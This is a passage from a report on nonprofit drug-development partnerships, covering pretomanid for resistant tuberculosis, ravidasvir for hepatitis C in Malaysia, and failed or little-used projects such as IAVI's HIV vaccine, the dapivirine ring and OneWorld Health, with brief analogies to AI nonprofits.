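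That evidence came from another nonprofit, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which paid for and ran the TB-PRACTECAL trial. TB Alliance advised on the design and supplied pretomanid. According to the *Article and Study Summary* from ICAP, a health centre at Columbia University, researchers in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan randomly assigned 552 patients to the standard treatment, which took 9 to 20 months, or to one of three six-month combinations based on BPaL. BPaLM, which adds a fourth drug, moxifloxacin, looked best after eight weeks of treatment and went on to a full comparison with the standard treatment.

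An independent committee advised the researchers to stop recruiting early because BPaLM was doing so well. *A 24-Week, All-Oral Regimen for Rifampin-Resistant Tuberculosis* (Nyang'wa, Berry and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among the 128 patients in the main analysis, 11 percent of those on BPaLM had a bad outcome, compared with 48 percent of those on standard treatment. Bad outcomes included death, relapse, treatment failure, stopping treatment and losing contact with the clinic. Serious side effects were also less common on BPaLM, at 19 percent compared with 59 percent on standard treatment.

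Most of the gap came from patients who stopped standard treatment early, so it does not mean that BPaLM kills bacteria four times as well. Among those who took their treatment as planned, the figures were 4 percent and 12 percent, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. ICAP adds that everyone knew which treatment each patient was taking. Of the 28 patients who stopped standard treatment early, 17 did so because of side effects, and doctors' or patients' expectations may have influenced some of the other 11. Still, patients have to finish a treatment for it to cure them, so a health service should care a great deal about a treatment that more people complete.

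In May 2022, WHO announced that countries could use BPaL and BPaLM routinely for most resistant tuberculosis, and it added this recommendation to its full guidelines that December. The recommendation was still conditional because there were no larger trials to confirm the result, as *Impact and cost-effectiveness of the 6-month BPaLM regimen for rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* explains.

### Licences, prices and a single supplier

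TB Alliance gave non-exclusive licences to five generic drug manufacturers. Mylan, which later became Viatris, got the first in 2019. Macleods got one a few months later and Lupin in 2021. Hongqi and Remington got theirs mainly to supply China and Pakistan.

Viatris agreed to a launch price of $364 per course, the lowest for any new tuberculosis drug. The whole BPaL combination then cost about $1,000, compared with $2,000 to $8,000 for some older treatments. Campaigners wanted $500, based on estimates of what the drugs cost to make.

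In 2022, ahead of the wider recommendation, TB Alliance helped arrange a volume guarantee, because manufacturers are reluctant to cut prices before they know how much they will sell. MedAccess, which finances health products, agreed to protect Viatris against lost revenue if orders fell short, and Viatris capped the price of pretomanid at $240. The full combination cost less than $400 by 2023 and $310 in 2025.

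TB Alliance can take credit for only part of this fall in price. Cutting the price of pretomanid from $364 to $240 saved $124 per course, about a fifth of the combination's total price drop of $600 or more by 2023. The rest came from price cuts to bedaquiline and linezolid, which other companies sold.

The licences created little competition at first. Before paying for a licensed manufacturer's drug, donors want proof of its quality, either approval from a strict regulator or clearance from WHO. Viatris got WHO's clearance in November 2020, Macleods in October 2024 and Lupin in September 2025, so for nearly four years Viatris was the only supplier that countries could use with donors' money. TB Alliance's *Accelerating Access through Product Development Partnerships* reports that the wait for a second supplier caused bottlenecks in early 2023, as demand rose sharply. Some interviewees told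 Moon and colleagues that doubts about supply had led countries to delay switching.

More suppliers would not necessarily have solved the problem. When the FDA approved pretomanid, only about 12,000 people worldwide were taking treatment for the kind of tuberculosis it covered. Several companies sharing such a small market might each have earned too little to stay in it. The price cap partly substituted for competition, but it could not protect patients from a problem at Viatris's factory. Other interviewees wanted TB Alliance to publish its licences so that buyers would know the terms when they negotiated.

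### Preparing national programmes

WHO's limited recommendation allowed countries to use BPaL in operational research, so in October 2020 TB Alliance started a project called LIFT-TB in seven countries, with money from South Korea's aid agency. Doctors there learned to use the treatment and collected results from ordinary clinics. In February 2023, two months after WHO updated its guidelines, one of the seven, Ukraine, became the first country to update its own.

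TB Alliance supported a separate pilot in Pakistan. *Experience of piloting BPaLM/BPaL for DR-TB care at selected sites in Pakistan* (Khan, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) reports that 116 patients took the treatment at four sites. TB Alliance also helped write a practical guide with partners in South Africa and set up a training centre with partners in the Philippines, so that people already running the treatment could advise those about to start.

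Health ministries also had to fund the treatment. A study commissioned by TB Alliance estimated that BPaL would cost 57 to 78 percent less than conventional treatment in Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nigeria. TB Alliance then built an online tool for other countries to estimate their own savings. TB Alliance had an obvious interest in showing that BPaL saved money, though a treatment that is so much shorter could easily do so.

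Donors expected TB Alliance to spend its grants on research, but some grants were flexible enough to pay for early work with countries. TB Alliance then raised more money from South Korea and Australia. Moon and colleagues warn that donors increasingly tie grants to particular research projects, which would make this hard to repeat.

### How many patients it reached

Moon and colleagues report that in 2024 more than 100 countries bought enough of the treatment for about 109,000 patients. This was 67 percent of global demand, as around 164,000 people were treated for resistant tuberculosis that year. Twenty-four of the 30 countries with the most multidrug-resistant tuberculosis were using the new treatment or had decided to. TB Alliance estimates that bedaquiline took at least nine years after its first approval to reach half its market.

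TB Alliance's own summary gives a higher share, "over 85%", because it divides the 150,000 or more courses that manufacturers shipped in the two years to December 2024 by one year's need, about 175,000. The same shipments would cover roughly 43 percent of two years' need. That figure is lower than 67 percent because it includes 2023, when many countries were only starting to switch. *Orchestrating Faster Access to Products of Non-Profit R&D* (Moon, Vieira and Large, 2025), the longer report behind the journal article, puts the share for 2024 at 63 percent, apparently because it assumed that more people were in treatment.

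The best figure for 2024 is 67 percent, but it measures purchases, and some of those tablets may have sat in warehouses. It also leaves out undiagnosed people. In 2019, health services found only 44 percent of the estimated new cases of drug-resistant tuberculosis, according to Mirzayev and colleagues.

TB Alliance and the Swiss National Science Foundation helped fund the study by Moon and colleagues. TB Alliance also supplied the list from which 15 of the 21 interviewees came, shared internal documents and commented on drafts. Moon sits on the board of another partnership, DNDi. The researchers disclose all of this, and these ties do not affect the dates of WHO's decisions. Their account of who deserves the credit is easier to doubt. They interviewed one person from a national tuberculosis programme and one who develops guidelines, so the study has little direct evidence of why governments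 switched. They also say they did not try to cover everything other organisations did.

### Why countries followed WHO's advice

WHO can't order a health ministry to buy a drug, but donors often require a WHO recommendation before they will pay for one. Many poorer countries pay for tuberculosis treatment with money from the Global Fund, a large international donor, and often buy the drugs through a related body, the Global Drug Facility. In July 2022, two months after WHO announced its new advice, the Global Fund began advising countries to consider switching. Ministries that followed WHO's advice could use donor money to pay for the better treatment.

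The timing supports this explanation. Countries could order pretomanid through the Global Drug Facility from late 2019, two months after the FDA approved it. Demand surged only after WHO recommended the drug for routine use. Other things, including the price and the evidence from TB-PRACTECAL, changed at about the same time, but they were not really separate causes. WHO changed its advice because of the new evidence, and TB Alliance sought the lower price because it expected WHO to make that change.

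WHO's independence probably helped too. A partnership wants people to use its product even if it earns nothing from sales, so governments have reason to discount its claims. WHO had already turned down TB Alliance's evidence once, which made its approval in 2022 more credible.

Without TB Alliance, treatment would still have improved. In 2020 WHO also recommended a 9-to-11-month course of tablets, built around bedaquiline and without pretomanid, for patients whose tuberculosis still responded to fluoroquinolones, an important group of reserve drugs. The six-month pretomanid treatment spared these patients a few months of treatment and some side effects. Patients with more resistant strains gained much more, since their alternative was 18 to 20 months of treatment. TB Alliance can reasonably claim to have brought both groups a six-month cure years earlier than they would otherwise have had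 it. It shares that credit with MSF, which ran the only one of the three trials that compared the new treatment with the old.

An AI nonprofit hoping to repeat this would need a better method, an outside body with WHO's standing, and funders or customers who withhold money from labs that ignore that body. TB Alliance also had no powerful opponent. Its combination contained Johnson & Johnson's drug bedaquiline, so the company had little reason to resist it.

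## Ravidasvir: a nonprofit hepatitis C drug in a profitable market

Hepatitis C was already a very profitable market for drug companies when DNDi, the partnership behind fexinidazole, began working on the disease. Gilead Sciences took in $55.5 billion between 2014 and 2017 from treatments containing sofosbuvir, which it had launched at $1,000 a pill. Both figures come from the *March 14, 2018 Letter to USTR re Malaysia Special 301*, which the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) sent to the US Trade Representative.

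The new treatments were also very effective. Hepatitis C is a blood-borne virus that can scar the liver and cause cancer, often decades after infection. The old treatment was 48 weeks of injections and cured about half of patients, according to the Ministry of Health Malaysia's *The Journey of Government Use Licences on Hepatitis C* (2019). Sofosbuvir and a second antiviral, taken as tablets for 12 weeks, cure more than 90 percent.

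DNDi was therefore offering an alternative to products that companies already sold at a large profit. Of the drug cases, this is the closest to frontier AI, where a nonprofit's model or method has to compete with what the labs already have. DNDi's task was easier in one respect, because it competed on price, and a health ministry can compare prices more easily than a buyer can judge the safety of an AI model.

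### The countries Gilead's licences left out

Gilead charged less in some countries than in the United States. It had licensed 11 Indian manufacturers to make generic versions of its hepatitis C drugs for 91 developing countries, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Malaysia Issues Compulsory License for Gilead Hepatitis C Drug*. The manufacturers could set their own prices and paid Gilead a royalty for its manufacturing process, according to Gilead's *Chronic Hepatitis C Treatment Expansion* (2015).

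Many middle-income countries could neither get the cheap generics nor afford the brand-name drugs. In 2016 the patent owners' licences for generic versions of the main hepatitis C drugs excluded 50 such countries, which had an estimated 43 percent of the world's infections, as Andrieux-Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficacy and safety of ravidasvir plus sofosbuvir in patients with chronic hepatitis*. One of them was Malaysia, which had more than 400,000 infected people and which Gilead regarded as too rich for the licence. DNDi had therefore chosen a group of patients whom companies saw as customers.

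### How the partners developed ravidasvir

Sofosbuvir blocks one of the proteins that the virus uses to copy itself, and doctors combine it with a drug that blocks another. Ravidasvir, daclatasvir and Gilead's velpatasvir all block this second protein. A small company, Presidio Pharmaceuticals, owned ravidasvir and licensed it to DNDi and Pharco, an Egyptian manufacturer, according to MIMS's *Ravidasvir boosts hepatitis C elimination*.

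In 2016 DNDi formed an alliance with Presidio, Pharco, the Malaysian manufacturer Pharmaniaga and Malaysia's health ministry. According to DNDi's account in the trade magazine The Medicine Maker, Pharco and Pharmaniaga worked on the active ingredient, the tablets, the remaining safety studies and the application to regulators, while DNDi coordinated the clinical trials. The Malaysian ministry and the Thai government each paid for their own country's part of the main trial. Other money came from British and Swiss aid, MSF and Pharmaniaga. The partners call this South-South collaboration, though the tablets that Malaysia first approved came from a factory in Italy, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia first to approve use of Ravida to treat Hepatitis C* (2021).

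Pharco promised to charge $300 for a 12-week course of both drugs once a regulator had approved ravidasvir. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that a further licence, through the nonprofit Medicines Patent Pool, expanded the territory, and that the two agreements together covered countries with 85.3 percent of the hepatitis C patients in the developing world.

### The main trial

The trial, STORM-C-1, enrolled 301 adults at ten public centres in Malaysia and Thailand between September 2016 and June 2017. Many were patients whom doctors had found hard to treat, including 81 with cirrhosis, 90 who also had HIV, and 99 whom the old injections had failed to cure. Everyone took ravidasvir and sofosbuvir once a day, for 24 weeks if they had cirrhosis and 12 weeks if they did not.

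Doctors consider a patient cured if tests find no virus 12 weeks after treatment ends. Andrieux-Meyer and colleagues found that 291 of the 300 patients in their main analysis, or 97 percent, met this standard, with a margin of error from 94 to 99 percent. They had set a target of 85 percent in advance. The cure rate was lowest for genotype 6, a strain found mainly in South-East Asia, at 13 of 16 patients. Nobody died, and three people stopped treatment because of side effects. A second stage added 302 patients, according to WHO's review of the drug.

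Like Nix-TB, the trial had no comparison group. This matters less here, because chronic hepatitis C rarely clears up by itself, so there is little doubt that the treatment works. But the trial could not show whether ravidasvir was better than the drugs already on sale.

The researchers compared their results with earlier studies of people who had both cirrhosis and genotype 3, a combination that is hard to treat. Ravidasvir and sofosbuvir cured 96 percent of these patients in 24 weeks. Daclatasvir and sofosbuvir cured 95 percent when French doctors gave them for 24 weeks, but only 63 and 67 percent in two studies where treatment lasted 12 weeks. On this evidence, ravidasvir is about as good as daclatasvir. It has a practical advantage for people with HIV, who could take it with common HIV drugs without changing any doses.

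### Why the price fell in Malaysia

Malaysia's health ministry began price talks with Gilead in May 2016. *Malaysia Inclusion In Gilead Voluntary Licence* (Rahman, 2017) reports that Gilead would not go below $12,000 for a 12-week course. Rahman worked on access to hepatitis C drugs for the Malaysian AIDS Council and had lobbied the ministry to override the patent. Within about two years, public hospitals were treating patients with generics. *Budget impact analysis of two treatment approaches for hepatitis C in Malaysia* (Azzeri, Dahlui and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of the drugs at about $300 a course.

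The price fall of about 97 percent could have resulted from the new drug, a government licence, competition among generic manufacturers, or a change in Gilead's own policy. A government-use licence lets a state make or import a patented product for its public services without the patent owner's consent. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property permits this under certain conditions.

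The order of events helps to separate the causes. The dates for 2016 to 2018 come mainly from the ministry and from emails between Gilead and American trade officials, which KEI obtained under freedom of information law and summarises in *Communications between Gilead and USTR regarding Malaysia compulsory license on HCV patents*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | Malaysia opens price talks with Gilead |
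| September 2016 | First patients join the ravidasvir trial |
| February 2017 | Licence proposal goes to the Malaysian Cabinet |
| 26 July 2017 | Pharmaniaga's supply agreement with Pharco and DNDi takes effect |
| 4 August 2017 | Cabinet approves the licence |
| 23 August 2017 | Gilead announces that its own licences will cover Malaysia |
| 18 September 2017 | Malaysia issues its licence, for three years from 15 October |
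| 20 November 2017 | Gilead publishes its revised licence |
| March 2018 | Generic sofosbuvir reaches 21 public hospitals |
| June 2021 | Malaysia gives ravidasvir conditional approval |
| 2022 | Ravidasvir goes on sale in Malaysia |

Ravidasvir can't have lowered the price by competing, because it went on sale about four years after the cheap generics reached hospitals. The prospect of competition might still have worried Gilead. Rahman thinks early news from the trial added to the pressure on the company, and the dates allow for this, since the first patients would have finished treatment in December 2016. But Gilead's correspondence barely supports this. In KEI's summary, Gilead first complained about the ravidasvir partnership in November 2017, after newspapers reported the supply agreement, and even that complaint was about the import of generic sofosbuvir.

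Ravidasvir's basic weakness as a competitor is that patients have to take it with sofosbuvir, and Gilead owned the sofosbuvir patents. Without some kind of licence for sofosbuvir, a Malaysian hospital could not have used DNDi's drug. An AI nonprofit would face the same difficulty if its safety tool needed access to the internals of a frontier lab's model, because the lab could refuse.

The case for the government licence is much stronger. Gilead made its announcement 19 days after the Cabinet's decision, when more than a year of talks with Malaysia had failed to produce a deal. In a letter to Malaysia's trade minister, Gilead attributed the change to discussions with officials, nongovernmental organisations and community groups, but the trade publication Pink Sheet headlined its report *Gilead Cornered Into Expanding Access To HIV, Hep C Drugs in Malaysia* (2017). Gilead added Thailand, Ukraine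 and Belarus at the same time, so Malaysia's plan may not have been the only reason. But campaigners in those countries were also pressing their governments to override or cancel Gilead's patents, according to Rahman.

The new price was so low because generic manufacturers were competing. *Public health round-up* reports that by September 2017 the Indian manufacturer Mylan was selling three months of sofosbuvir for as little as $260, and that countries including Rwanda and Viet Nam were buying generics. Malaysia's licence let it buy in a market where manufacturers had already lowered prices.

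It is harder to say what would have happened if Malaysia had accepted Gilead's offer and dropped its own licence. Azzeri and colleagues estimate that sofosbuvir and velpatasvir, which Malaysia could get through Gilead's licence, would cost about $480 for 12 weeks. So Gilead's new policy would probably also have removed most of the gap between $12,000 and $300, though perhaps later. For patients with cirrhosis, this combination was cheaper than daclatasvir and sofosbuvir, which they needed for 24 weeks at about $600. Malaysia may therefore have gained more from the threat of its own licence than from the licence.

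DNDi may also have helped less visibly, by giving Malaysia a supplier of sofosbuvir. A government needs to be confident of a supply before it overrides a patent, and Pharmaniaga, the company Malaysia authorised to use the sofosbuvir patent, already had an agreement with Pharco and DNDi for both drugs. The ministry's cheap sofosbuvir came from Egypt, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO lists Malaysian-developed hepatitis C drug as essential medicine* (2023). The licence could probably have worked without DNDi, since other generic manufacturers existed, but the partnership likely made it easier to use.

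### What the published prices cover

In August 2026, Swissinfo wrote that DNDi's drug initially sold for less than $300 in Malaysia, while a patented drug for the same disease cost $11,000. It credited the nonprofit model with the difference. The article doesn't name the patented drug or give the year, but the $11,000 figure is close to the $12,000 that Gilead wanted in 2016. Other published prices differ mainly because they include different drugs.

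| Price | When | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $70,000 | 2017 | A full course at the Malaysian market price | DNDi |
| $12,000 | 2016 | Gilead's lowest offer to the ministry, 12 weeks | Rahman |
| From $260 | 2017 | Mylan's sofosbuvir alone, three months | *Public health round-up* |
| $300 | Promised in 2017 | Ravidasvir and sofosbuvir, 12 weeks | DNDi |
| Under $300 | By 2021 | Sofosbuvir alone, under Malaysia's licence | The Medicine Maker |
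| About $300 | 2021 dollars | Sofosbuvir and daclatasvir, 12 weeks | Azzeri and colleagues |
| $300–$500 | After ravidasvir's launch | Ravidasvir and sofosbuvir, 12 weeks | MIMS |

The comparison with $11,000 is a misleading measure of what ravidasvir achieved. By the time patients could get ravidasvir outside a trial, Malaysia had been using daclatasvir and sofosbuvir for four years. Treatment with ravidasvir cost about the same as that combination, or somewhat more.

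A shorter course may give ravidasvir a price advantage. A later Malaysian study found that eight weeks worked about as well as 12 for patients without cirrhosis, and Malaysia approved the shorter course in 2025. DNDi expects this to cut the cost of treatment by about 40 percent (*Hepatitis C*, 2025). Malaysian doctors will keep checking for drug resistance for five years.

### Gilead's case, and the reply

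Gilead argued that Malaysia's licence was unnecessary. Gilead's own licence covered public and private patients and included its HIV and hepatitis B drugs, while Malaysia's covered only sofosbuvir for use in government hospitals and clinics. Gilead told the government that seizing rights might discourage companies from offering voluntary licences, which could help more patients sooner. It told American officials that Malaysia may have broken TRIPS and that other countries would take note. An industry lobbyist complained to the same officials that Gilead had "tried to do everything right on pricing".

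KEI agreed that Gilead's licence was broader, but argued that if Gilead was itself authorising generic sofosbuvir for Malaysia, it was hard to see how Malaysia's narrower licence harmed the company. A stronger point against Gilead is that it kept Malaysia out of its licensing programme until the Cabinet acted. Its voluntary licence is therefore weak evidence that governments can get such licences without threatening to act.

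Gilead has a stronger case on the number of patients treated. Gilead (2019) estimated that 1.7 million people in developing countries were receiving hepatitis C treatments based on its drugs, many of them through licensed generics. Whatever its motives for leaving out middle-income countries, its licences reached far more people than ravidasvir's trials did.

Malaysia faced some political pressure over its decision. American drug industry groups asked the US Trade Representative in 2018 to put Malaysia in its most serious category of offenders against intellectual property, and asked again in 2019. The office declined the first request but opened a special review of the country. Intellectual Property Watch (2019) reports that MSF urged Malaysia's government to resist the pressure. Gilead also obtained a formal hearing, which ended without agreement, according to *Right of Government Section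 84 of the Patent Act 1983*, a note published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Malaysia could resist a company and its home government, as a small nonprofit could not have, because it had legal authority over the patent and a public health service that would buy the drug.

### How many people have used it

According to DNDi, three countries have registered ravidasvir: Malaysia and Egypt in 2021, and Thailand in April 2026. The Thai approval came almost ten years after the trial began. In August 2026 Brazil was still considering the drug, and DNDi's partners were still talking to Argentina's regulator. The licences permit sales across most of the developing world, so in most places legal rights have not held ravidasvir back.

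There appears to be no public count of the patients who have taken ravidasvir. About 600 took it in the STORM-C-1 trial. Bernama (2021), Malaysia's national news agency, wrongly credited ravidasvir and sofosbuvir with curing more than 10,000 Malaysians since mid-2018. Malaysia did not approve ravidasvir until the month of that report, and the national programme had been using daclatasvir with sofosbuvir since 2018, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New Malaysia-made hepatitis drug gets conditional approval* (2021), so most of those cures must have come from that combination.

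WHO added ravidasvir to its list of essential medicines in 2023 as an alternative to existing drugs, which was much weaker support than it gave pretomanid. Campaigners at Treatment Action Group still welcomed the listing in *TAG Welcomes Addition of Ravidasvir to WHO Essential Medicines List*, because it gave middle-income countries that Gilead left out another affordable option. A second option also protects a health service if its usual supplier fails.

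But another cheap drug now solves only a small part of the problem. Most people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, and finding them costs money. DNDi now lists low public awareness and the difficulty of funding tests among the biggest threats to eliminating the disease. Azzeri and colleagues expected Malaysia's existing programme to treat fewer than 20,000 people in its first five years, even at generic prices.

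Developing ravidasvir was still reasonable insurance against high prices for the second drug in the treatment. Malaysia turned out not to need that insurance much, but in 2016 DNDi could not know that Malaysia would override the patent or that Gilead would give way.

### Whether companies changed their behaviour elsewhere

In August 2017, Gilead added four countries to its licences, the clearest change in company policy connected with this case. The pressure on Gilead's patents explains the decision better than the ravidasvir trial does, because Ukraine and Belarus got the same terms without such a trial. Thailand, also among the four, was running part of the trial, and DNDi could plausibly argue that a government with a rival treatment in development bargains from a stronger position.

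There is no good evidence that any company has cut a price or widened a licence because of ravidasvir since the drug went on sale. Even DNDi says only that an affordable eight-week cure "could" increase competitive pressure in markets where a few expensive products dominate. Regulators have not yet approved ravidasvir in most of the markets where it might have that effect.

Other governments took more interest in the licence. In January 2018 a Gilead executive warned American officials that, since Malaysia acted, Chile's parliament and Colombia's health ministry had made similar announcements about hepatitis C drugs. The executive asked to meet the US Trade Representative about this.

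## Drug partnerships whose products failed or were not adopted

Ravidasvir worked, but by the time it became available, cheap competing drugs had taken its market. Many nonprofit projects do not get that far. Researchers may find nothing that works, trials may show that a product has only a small effect, a regulator may reject it, health services may prefer an alternative, or the developer may run out of money. The reason for failure matters because a large grant can rescue a developer that is short of money but cannot make a drug more effective.

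### IAVI and the HIV vaccine

The International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (now IAVI), the partnership that grew out of the 1994 Bellagio conference, started work in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no HIV vaccine. *Preventing HIV in women in Africa*, a 2025 review, doesn't discuss vaccines in detail, on the grounds that they could not yet have any real-world impact.

HIV mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often don't work against another. In the early 2000s IAVI tested a vaccine with researchers in Oxford and Nairobi, but only a minority of volunteers had a measurable immune response, and IAVI dropped it. None of IAVI's own candidates has since reached the large trials that show whether a vaccine prevents infection.

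IAVI's most promising result comes from a much earlier stage of testing. A few people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of the virus. IAVI now hopes to use a series of different vaccines to get healthy people to make them too. In the small IAVI G001 trial, reported in 2022, 35 of the 36 people who received the first vaccine in such a series produced the kind of immune cell that researchers wanted. Those cells would need several more rounds of vaccination before they could make useful antibodies, so the trial gave no evidence that anyone in it was better protected from HIV.

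The search has had other useful results. PATH's *Keeping the Promise*, a report on a coalition of partnerships, explains that IAVI's donors funded the discovery of antibodies that might themselves prevent or treat HIV, and that the first of these had entered human trials. IAVI has applied the same techniques to snakebite, with British government money, and to shigella, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. It also adapted one of its vaccine technologies for Covid-19 with the drug company Merck, but Merck abandoned that vaccine in January 2021 because it produced weaker immune responses than natural infection.

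IAVI's project failed at the discovery stage, and more money would probably not have fixed it. IAVI was well funded for its field. Danielle Navarro's literature review, *Product Development Partnerships*, lists it among the three best-funded partnerships of 2016, which together received at least 40 to 50 percent of that year's $420 million in funding. Richer organisations have also failed to develop an effective vaccine. The best result in any large trial is 31 percent protection, from a Thai study that reported in 2009, and a later South African trial of a similar vaccine found no protection.

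The donors may still have been right to pay. About 1.3 million people caught HIV in 2023, so even a small chance of a vaccine was worth a great deal. Donors to an AI nonprofit with an unproven idea for safer training are making a similar bet and should expect to lose fairly often.

### The dapivirine ring

The International Partnership for Microbicides (IPM) developed a product that works, a flexible silicone ring that a woman inserts in her vagina and replaces every month. The ring slowly releases dapivirine, a drug that stops HIV from copying itself. Johnson & Johnson gave IPM the rights to the drug, and development took 16 years. IPM wanted to give women a method they could control themselves, without having to remember a daily pill or persuade a partner to use a condom.

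Two large trials compared the ring with an identical one that contained no drug. ASPIRE enrolled 2,629 women in Malawi, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe between 2012 and 2015. *Greater dapivirine release from the dapivirine vaginal ring* reports that the ring reduced new infections by 27 percent, though the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 46 percent. *New Biomedical Technologies and Strategies for Prevention of HIV* reports a 31 percent reduction in the Ring Study, which enrolled 1,959 women in South Africa and Uganda. PATH later gave a figure of 35 percent for the same trial.

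Part of the problem was that many women did not wear the ring all the time. When the ASPIRE researchers left out two sites where use was poor, the reduction in risk rose to 37 percent. Later analyses measured how much drug was left in each used ring and found up to 54 percent protection among the women who had used it most, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Those women may also have been more careful in other ways, so 54 percent is probably too high. The daily pill protects far better, reducing the risk by about 90 percent or more when people take it as directed.

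The European Medicines Agency gave the ring a favourable opinion in 2020, for use in developing countries by women at high risk who could not or did not want to take the pill. WHO conditionally recommended it in 2021 as an additional choice. But IPM withdrew its American application on 9 December 2021 because the FDA had indicated that the data were "unlikely to support US approval" (IPM, 2021). As with pretomanid, the regulators were considering different patients. The European agency was considering African women with few alternatives, while the FDA was considering American women, who could already get the pill and would soon be able to get an injection.

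Zeda Rosenberg, IPM's founder, told The Hospitalist that these alternatives and the relatively small number of American women with HIV had made approval very unlikely. Dázon Dixon Diallo, who runs the American nonprofit SisterLove, called the reasoning an insult to Black women, who account for most new infections among American women. She had a point about access, since only 7 percent of the American women who could have benefited from HIV prevention drugs were taking any at the end of 2018. Yvette Raphael, a South African campaigner, feared that African regulators would follow the FDA's lead.

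EATG's *WHO continues to support its conditional recommendation for the dapivirine vaginal ring* (2021) reports that WHO restated its support for the ring on the day of the withdrawal. By May 2022, several African governments had approved the ring and the Global Fund had added it to its purchasing catalogue, according to AVAC's *Statement on the Dapivirine Ring for Women* (2022).

*PrEP choice in the real world* (Fonner, Irungu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on later use. It reports on 3,967 women at 27 public clinics in Kenya, Lesotho, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Between May 2023 and July 2024, staff offered most of them a choice between the pill and the ring.

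| | Daily pill | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it at the first visit | 66% | 30% |
| Came back after one month | 33% | 55% |
| Median time before stopping | 95 days | 169 days |

The ring did better here than its trial results might suggest. Among women who were already taking the pill and had a choice, 44 percent switched to the ring. This matters because the ring could provide nearly as much total protection as the pill. By a crude calculation, a pill that cuts risk by 90 percent for 95 days provides the equivalent of about 86 days of complete protection. A ring used for 169 days provides about 51 days if it cuts risk by 30 percent, and about 85 if it cuts risk by 50 percent. *User and healthcare provider early experiences with the PrEP ring* gives 50 percent as the modelled effect of consistent use. The calculation probably favours the pill, because ring users reported sticking to their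 method more closely.

Still, women chose their own method, so those who picked the ring may have been more determined to keep using it. The clinics also had extra training and support. *Preventing HIV in women in Africa* reports that in ordinary practice, women are often offered only condoms and the daily pill.

The ring now faces a much stronger competitor in lenacapavir, a Gilead injection given only twice a year. *The science at HIVR4P 2024* reports that it cut infections to 96 percent below the expected rate in a trial among men and transgender people who have sex with men. In a companion trial, none of the 2,134 young African women who got the injection caught HIV. A generic version received tentative American approval in autumn 2026. According to allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026), it should cost about the same as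 the pill, with the first supplies due by the end of the year. Some women will still prefer the ring, but it is likely to be the best available option for fewer women.

The ring's main weakness was its evidence, which led to the trouble with the FDA. More money could have paid for another trial, but Rosenberg said that a new one would have to be large and compare the ring with an HIV-prevention pill or injection, and would be hard to fund. The ring would probably have lost that comparison. IPM might have achieved more by spending extra money on a ring that also prevents pregnancy, which could attract women who aren't worried enough about HIV to use a separate product. But the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had stopped funding this line of research, partly because the ring protected women less well than drugs that circulate through the whole body.

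In its main announcements about the ring, IPM thanks five governments and the Gates Foundation but does not give a total cost. Work on rings continues. EMA's *European Union Risk Management Plan for the Dapivirine Vaginal Ring* (2025), filed in July 2025, adds safety data on users as young as 16, and GHTC's *Research Roundup* (2026) reported an HIV prevention ring approval that November.

### OneWorld Health

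When Victoria Hale applied in 1998 to set up a nonprofit drug company, the IRS refused, saying the pharmaceutical industry was profitable and did not need one. It relented in 2001, and Hale's Institute for OneWorld Health became the first nonprofit drug company in the US. The Scientist's *The Profits of Nonprofit* reports that the institute later received more than $200 million from the Gates Foundation.

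OneWorld Health's first drug was for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that sand flies spread and that is nearly always fatal without treatment. In parts of the Indian state of Bihar, the standard drug failed in up to 65 percent of patients, according to *Phase 4 Pharmacovigilance Trial of Paromomycin Injection*, and another required a six-hour intravenous infusion. OneWorld Health tested a course of injections of paromomycin, an old off-patent antibiotic. The work cost nearly $50 million, mostly from the Gates Foundation, according to the magazine GOOD. India approved the drug in 2006, and a course cost less than $20.

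Paromomycin was a success by the usual measures, but it reached few patients in South Asia, the region for which OneWorld Health had first developed it. OneWorld Health's *Paromomycin Intramuscular Injection*, a leaflet from August 2012, estimates that about 24,000 patients had received the drug since 2009, only 2,300 of them in South Asia. The Indian company Gland Pharma could make 65,000 ampoules a day if it had enough of the active ingredient, so manufacturing was not the obstacle.

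A competitor to paromomycin had become cheaper and easier to use. In 2007 WHO persuaded Gilead to sell AmBisome, a safer form of the drug that needed the six-hour drip, at 10 percent of its original price in the region. Researchers then found that a single infusion cured more than 95 percent of patients, and WHO made it the first-choice treatment there, according to *Towards elimination of visceral leishmaniasis in the Indian subcontinent*. Paromomycin on its own took three weeks of daily injections. Reported cases in India also fell from 33,187 in 2011 to 6,245 in 2016, according to *Field safety and effectiveness of new visceral leishmaniasis treatment regimens*.

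Paromomycin came to be used in East Africa, where DNDi sponsored a trial of it combined with an older drug. The combination worked as well as the older drug alone and took less time. In 2010, WHO's experts recommended it as the first treatment to try.

OneWorld Health's other big project was a way to make artemisinin, the main ingredient of the best malaria drugs, with genetically engineered yeast. Artemisinin normally comes from a farmed plant, and its price swung wildly as farmers planted too little and then too much. The Gates Foundation put in $64 million, and Sanofi built a factory that could supply about a third of world demand. Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance* (2016) reports that Sanofi began selling drugs made this way in 2014 but produced no yeast-based artemisinin in 2015. Plant artemisinin was selling for under $250 a kilogram,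 while Sanofi needed $350 to $400 to break even. Other drugmakers were also reluctant to buy a key ingredient from a direct competitor. An AI nonprofit could run into the same reluctance if it developed a safety tool with one frontier lab and hoped the others would depend on it.

OneWorld Health did not survive until then. *OneWorld, Sanofi a year away with semisynthetic malaria drug* reported in September 2011 that the organisation had given up its offices in San Francisco's financial district and cut half its staff to save cash. Three months later PATH (2011) announced that OneWorld Health would become its affiliate and that the chief executive, Richard Chin, would leave. By July 2012 OneWorld Health's drug projects were a PATH programme.

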